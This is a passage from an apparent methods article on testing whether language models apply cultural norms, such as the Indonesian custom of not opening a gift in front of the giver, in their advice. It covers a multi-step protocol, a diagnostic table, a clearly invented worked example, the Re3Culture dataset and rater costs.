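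1. Ask the closed item 20 times, with the options in each order ten times. Then ask it about a country with the opposite custom.
2. Ask for the custom without options: "What do people in Indonesia usually do with a wrapped present when a guest hands it to them?"
3. Ask for advice with no cultural cue: "A colleague has just handed me a wrapped present at my birthday party. What should I do with it?" Collect 20 replies.
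4. Ask the same question 20 times with "I live in Indonesia" in front.
5. Ask it 20 times with the country and the norm: "People in Indonesia usually don't open a present in front of the person who gave it."
6. Show 40 Indonesian raters the most typical reply from step 4. Ask whether it is acceptable, and then have them compare it with a reply that follows the norm.
7. Have two other Indonesians mark and categorise the faults in a sample of the replies.

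Asking about a second country in step 1 shows whether the model relies on general good manners. The study of taboos used the same check. It asked about giving a green hat to a man in China, where it implies that his wife is unfaithful, and to a man in Saudi Arabia, where it is welcome.

Step 3 measures the model's default, and only the change between steps 3 and 4 is informative about Indonesia.

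The advice prompts must make the norm relevant without revealing it. *CRISP* (2026), which builds scenarios of this kind, checks whether a scenario calls for the intended norm and whether it reveals that norm. "My colleague looks uneasy as I reach for the ribbon" would fail the second check. The sentence stating the norm in step 5 can also help the model too much if its writer has the question in mind. Kim and colleagues avoided this by preparing their added facts without access to the question. A further prompt with a false norm, like those Arif and colleagues used, shows whether the model follows whatever it reads.

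For step 6, the second reply should copy the first and change only the advice about the present. Otherwise raters may choose the better-written reply. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Even among the pairs of replies whose values differed most, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned values. An LLM sorted the explanations, and people may not mention everything that influenced them, but a vote without a reason is still weak evidence about a norm.

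Raters should judge acceptability before they see the second reply, since an acceptable reply can look poor beside a better one. They should also say whether they know of any rule about opening presents. For step 7, a list of required points and penalties, like the one for Saudi dialect, helps the coders notice omissions.

### From results to diagnoses

The table shows how to read the main patterns. "Knowledge questions" refers to steps 1 and 2, and the raters' column refers to the advice the model gave when the country was named.

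| Knowledge questions | Advice, country named | Advice, norm stated | Local raters | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows the norm | Follows the norm | Accept | No fault, whatever the model advises without a cue |
| Wrong | Goes against it | Follows the norm | Object | Missing knowledge, which leads to a norm violation |
| Right | Goes against it | Follows the norm | Object | Unused knowledge, which leads to a norm violation |
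| Right | Goes against it | Goes against it | Object | Norm violation by a model that rejects the norm or can't apply it |
| Right or wrong | Goes against it | Either | Accept | Plausible variation, and the key is too narrow |
| Wrong | Goes against it | Goes against it | Object | Norm violation, but the cause is ambiguous |
| Wrong | Follows the norm | Follows the norm | Accept | Ambiguous: a faulty closed item, or general good manners |
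| Right only with options | Goes against it | Follows the norm | Object | Ambiguous: partial knowledge, or options that give the answer away |
| Right | Leaves the custom out | Follows the norm | Accept | Ambiguous: a harmless omission, or unused knowledge |
| Right or wrong | Goes against it | Either | Divided | A contested norm, so neither variation nor violation |

Researchers can follow up most of the ambiguous rows with little extra work. If a model breaks the norm even after reading it, they can add a sentence explaining how the norm applies, as Kim and colleagues did. If the model answers correctly only when given options, the question about a second country can show whether the options gave the answer away. Researchers should repeat the knowledge questions in Indonesian before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

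The omission is harder to resolve. Researchers must decide before reading any replies whether "Thank her warmly" alone would be enough for the host.

### Three items with the same score

Here is an invented case. A test covers three norms in one country: when to open a present, whether to take food to a host's home, and whom to greet first in a room. A model chooses the documented answer 18 times out of 20 on each, so a multiple-choice benchmark would give all three items the same score. The other steps give these results:

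| Invented results | Opening a present | Taking food | Greeting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed item, right choices | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Closed item about a country with the opposite custom | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Question without options | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Advice that follows the norm, no cue | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Advice that follows the norm, country named | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
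| Advice that follows the norm, norm stated | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Raters who accept the typical reply | 3 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Raters who prefer the reply that follows the norm | 37 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Diagnosis | Unused knowledge | Plausible variation | Missing knowledge |

The model has learned the custom about presents, since it can state it without being given options and correctly states the opposite custom for another country. Yet it usually gives the wrong advice until the prompt states the norm, and nearly all the raters object. The error is a norm violation that results from unused knowledge. More training on facts about the country would probably help little, so the developer should work on getting the model to apply what it has already learned.

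The model's results for food are almost the same, but here 27 of the 40 raters accept its usual advice, which is to arrive empty-handed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 80%, well above any of the cut-offs discussed earlier for a variant, so the answer key should be corrected. A majority still prefer the reply that follows the norm, so a pairwise vote alone would have counted the model's advice as a loss.

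On greetings, the model picks the same option for both countries and can't describe the custom when asked without options. It probably made its 18 correct choices because that option sounds polite anywhere. It might still have learned this country's custom and lack only the other country's, but its failure on the question without options makes that unlikely. Its advice breaks the norm here too, and the model needs the missing information, either in training or in the prompt.

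We could not tell the first item from the third using only the raters' verdicts, or from the second using only the model's answers.

### Answers from four Asian countries

Collecting local judgments is the expensive part, so it helps to reuse existing ones. Re3Culture, a dataset Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 4,219 questions about situations such as family obligations and work, with answers from about 500 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant answered once with what they believed their community expects and once with their own view. For each answer, they ranked the values behind it and listed one to three practices to avoid.

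One question asks whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. A participant in Singapore, answering for the community, wrote that people should be humble about their successes and should not take credit for others' work. Answering personally, the participant wrote that nobody should have to stay in the background, and objected to embarrassing someone in public to gain praise.

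In a mixed protocol, the record's practices to avoid could become penalties in error coding. Its two perspectives help identify plausible variation, because a reply may depart from what people think their community expects but match what many of them would do.

Researchers can't use Re3Culture to estimate the share of people who would accept a model's reply. It has 6,402 annotations, or about one and a half per question, and no question has more than three annotators. Participants also wrote their own answers rather than judging a model's. Researchers could use the dataset to find promising questions and write criteria, but they would still have to recruit raters.

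The dataset's quality rules may also have shaped the answers. Reviewers sent work back if a participant's personal and community answers were very similar in more than 80% of cases. Participants who agreed with their community would have had to revise their answers, so the dataset may exaggerate the difference between the two perspectives. Reviewers could also return community answers they considered stereotypical or typical of only a very small minority, which protects against careless work but may remove some real variation.

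### Rater time and accumulated errors

Yao and colleagues paid between $15 an hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and management. At those rates, a test of 1,000 items, with 40 raters each spending five minutes on every item, would take about 3,300 hours and cost $50,000 to $95,000 before any error coding. Cost also limited the human scoring in the Igbo study to a fifth of the questions.

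Writing good items is also hard. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to generate 1,964 candidate questions, of which 623 met all eleven automatic criteria. Many of the others failed only because a weak model could answer them. The researchers had the budget for human annotators to check 301 of the 623, and the annotators found defects in 49 of those.

The model's steps need no raters, so it makes sense to run them on every item and send only some items to people. The best ones to send are those where the closed answer conflicts with the advice, the advice contradicts the key, or a mistake would do real harm, as at a funeral or in a hospital. If a quarter of the 1,000 items qualify, the cost falls to between $12,500 and $24,000. Raters should also see a random sample of the rest, because a model that agrees with a wrong key will appear correct at every step.

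Errors add up across the steps. If a diagnosis depends on four results and each is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), assuming the errors are independent. Repeating the prompts reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if an LLM judge is consistently too lenient or the stated norm is wrong.

Selecting items by their results can make this worse. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 norms and guesses between two options on the other 20. When it gives advice, it fails to use 20 of the norms it knows and gives bad advice on all 20 it doesn't know. If researchers ask each closed item once, about ten of the guesses will be right, so about 30 items will look like unused knowledge and about a third of those diagnoses will be false. If they require a right answer in both option orders, only about five guesses will be right both times, and the false share will fall to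 about a fifth. Asking the question without options should remove most of the remaining false diagnoses.

### Why the results should stay separate

Bagheri Nezhad opposes a single "culture score" and wants researchers to publish an evaluation's assumptions so that others can check them. Averaging the steps would also hide the pattern that the diagnoses depend on. A model that scores 90% on closed items and 50% on advice has the same average as one that scores 70% on both, but only the first shows a large gap between what it recognises and what it does.

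The Igbo study shows how misleading a total score can be. Its linguist gave up to two marks each for accuracy, cultural depth, language and suitability. Four of the models averaged between 2.9 and 3.1 out of 8 overall, but at most 0.10 out of 2 for accuracy. Almost all their marks came from writing fluently and responding suitably.

An average would also penalise the model for plausible variation that the answer key wrongly excludes. Researchers who need a ranking can publish the closed-item scores separately. They can then report how many items received each diagnosis and how many remained ambiguous, and release the individual ratings so that others can apply different cut-offs.
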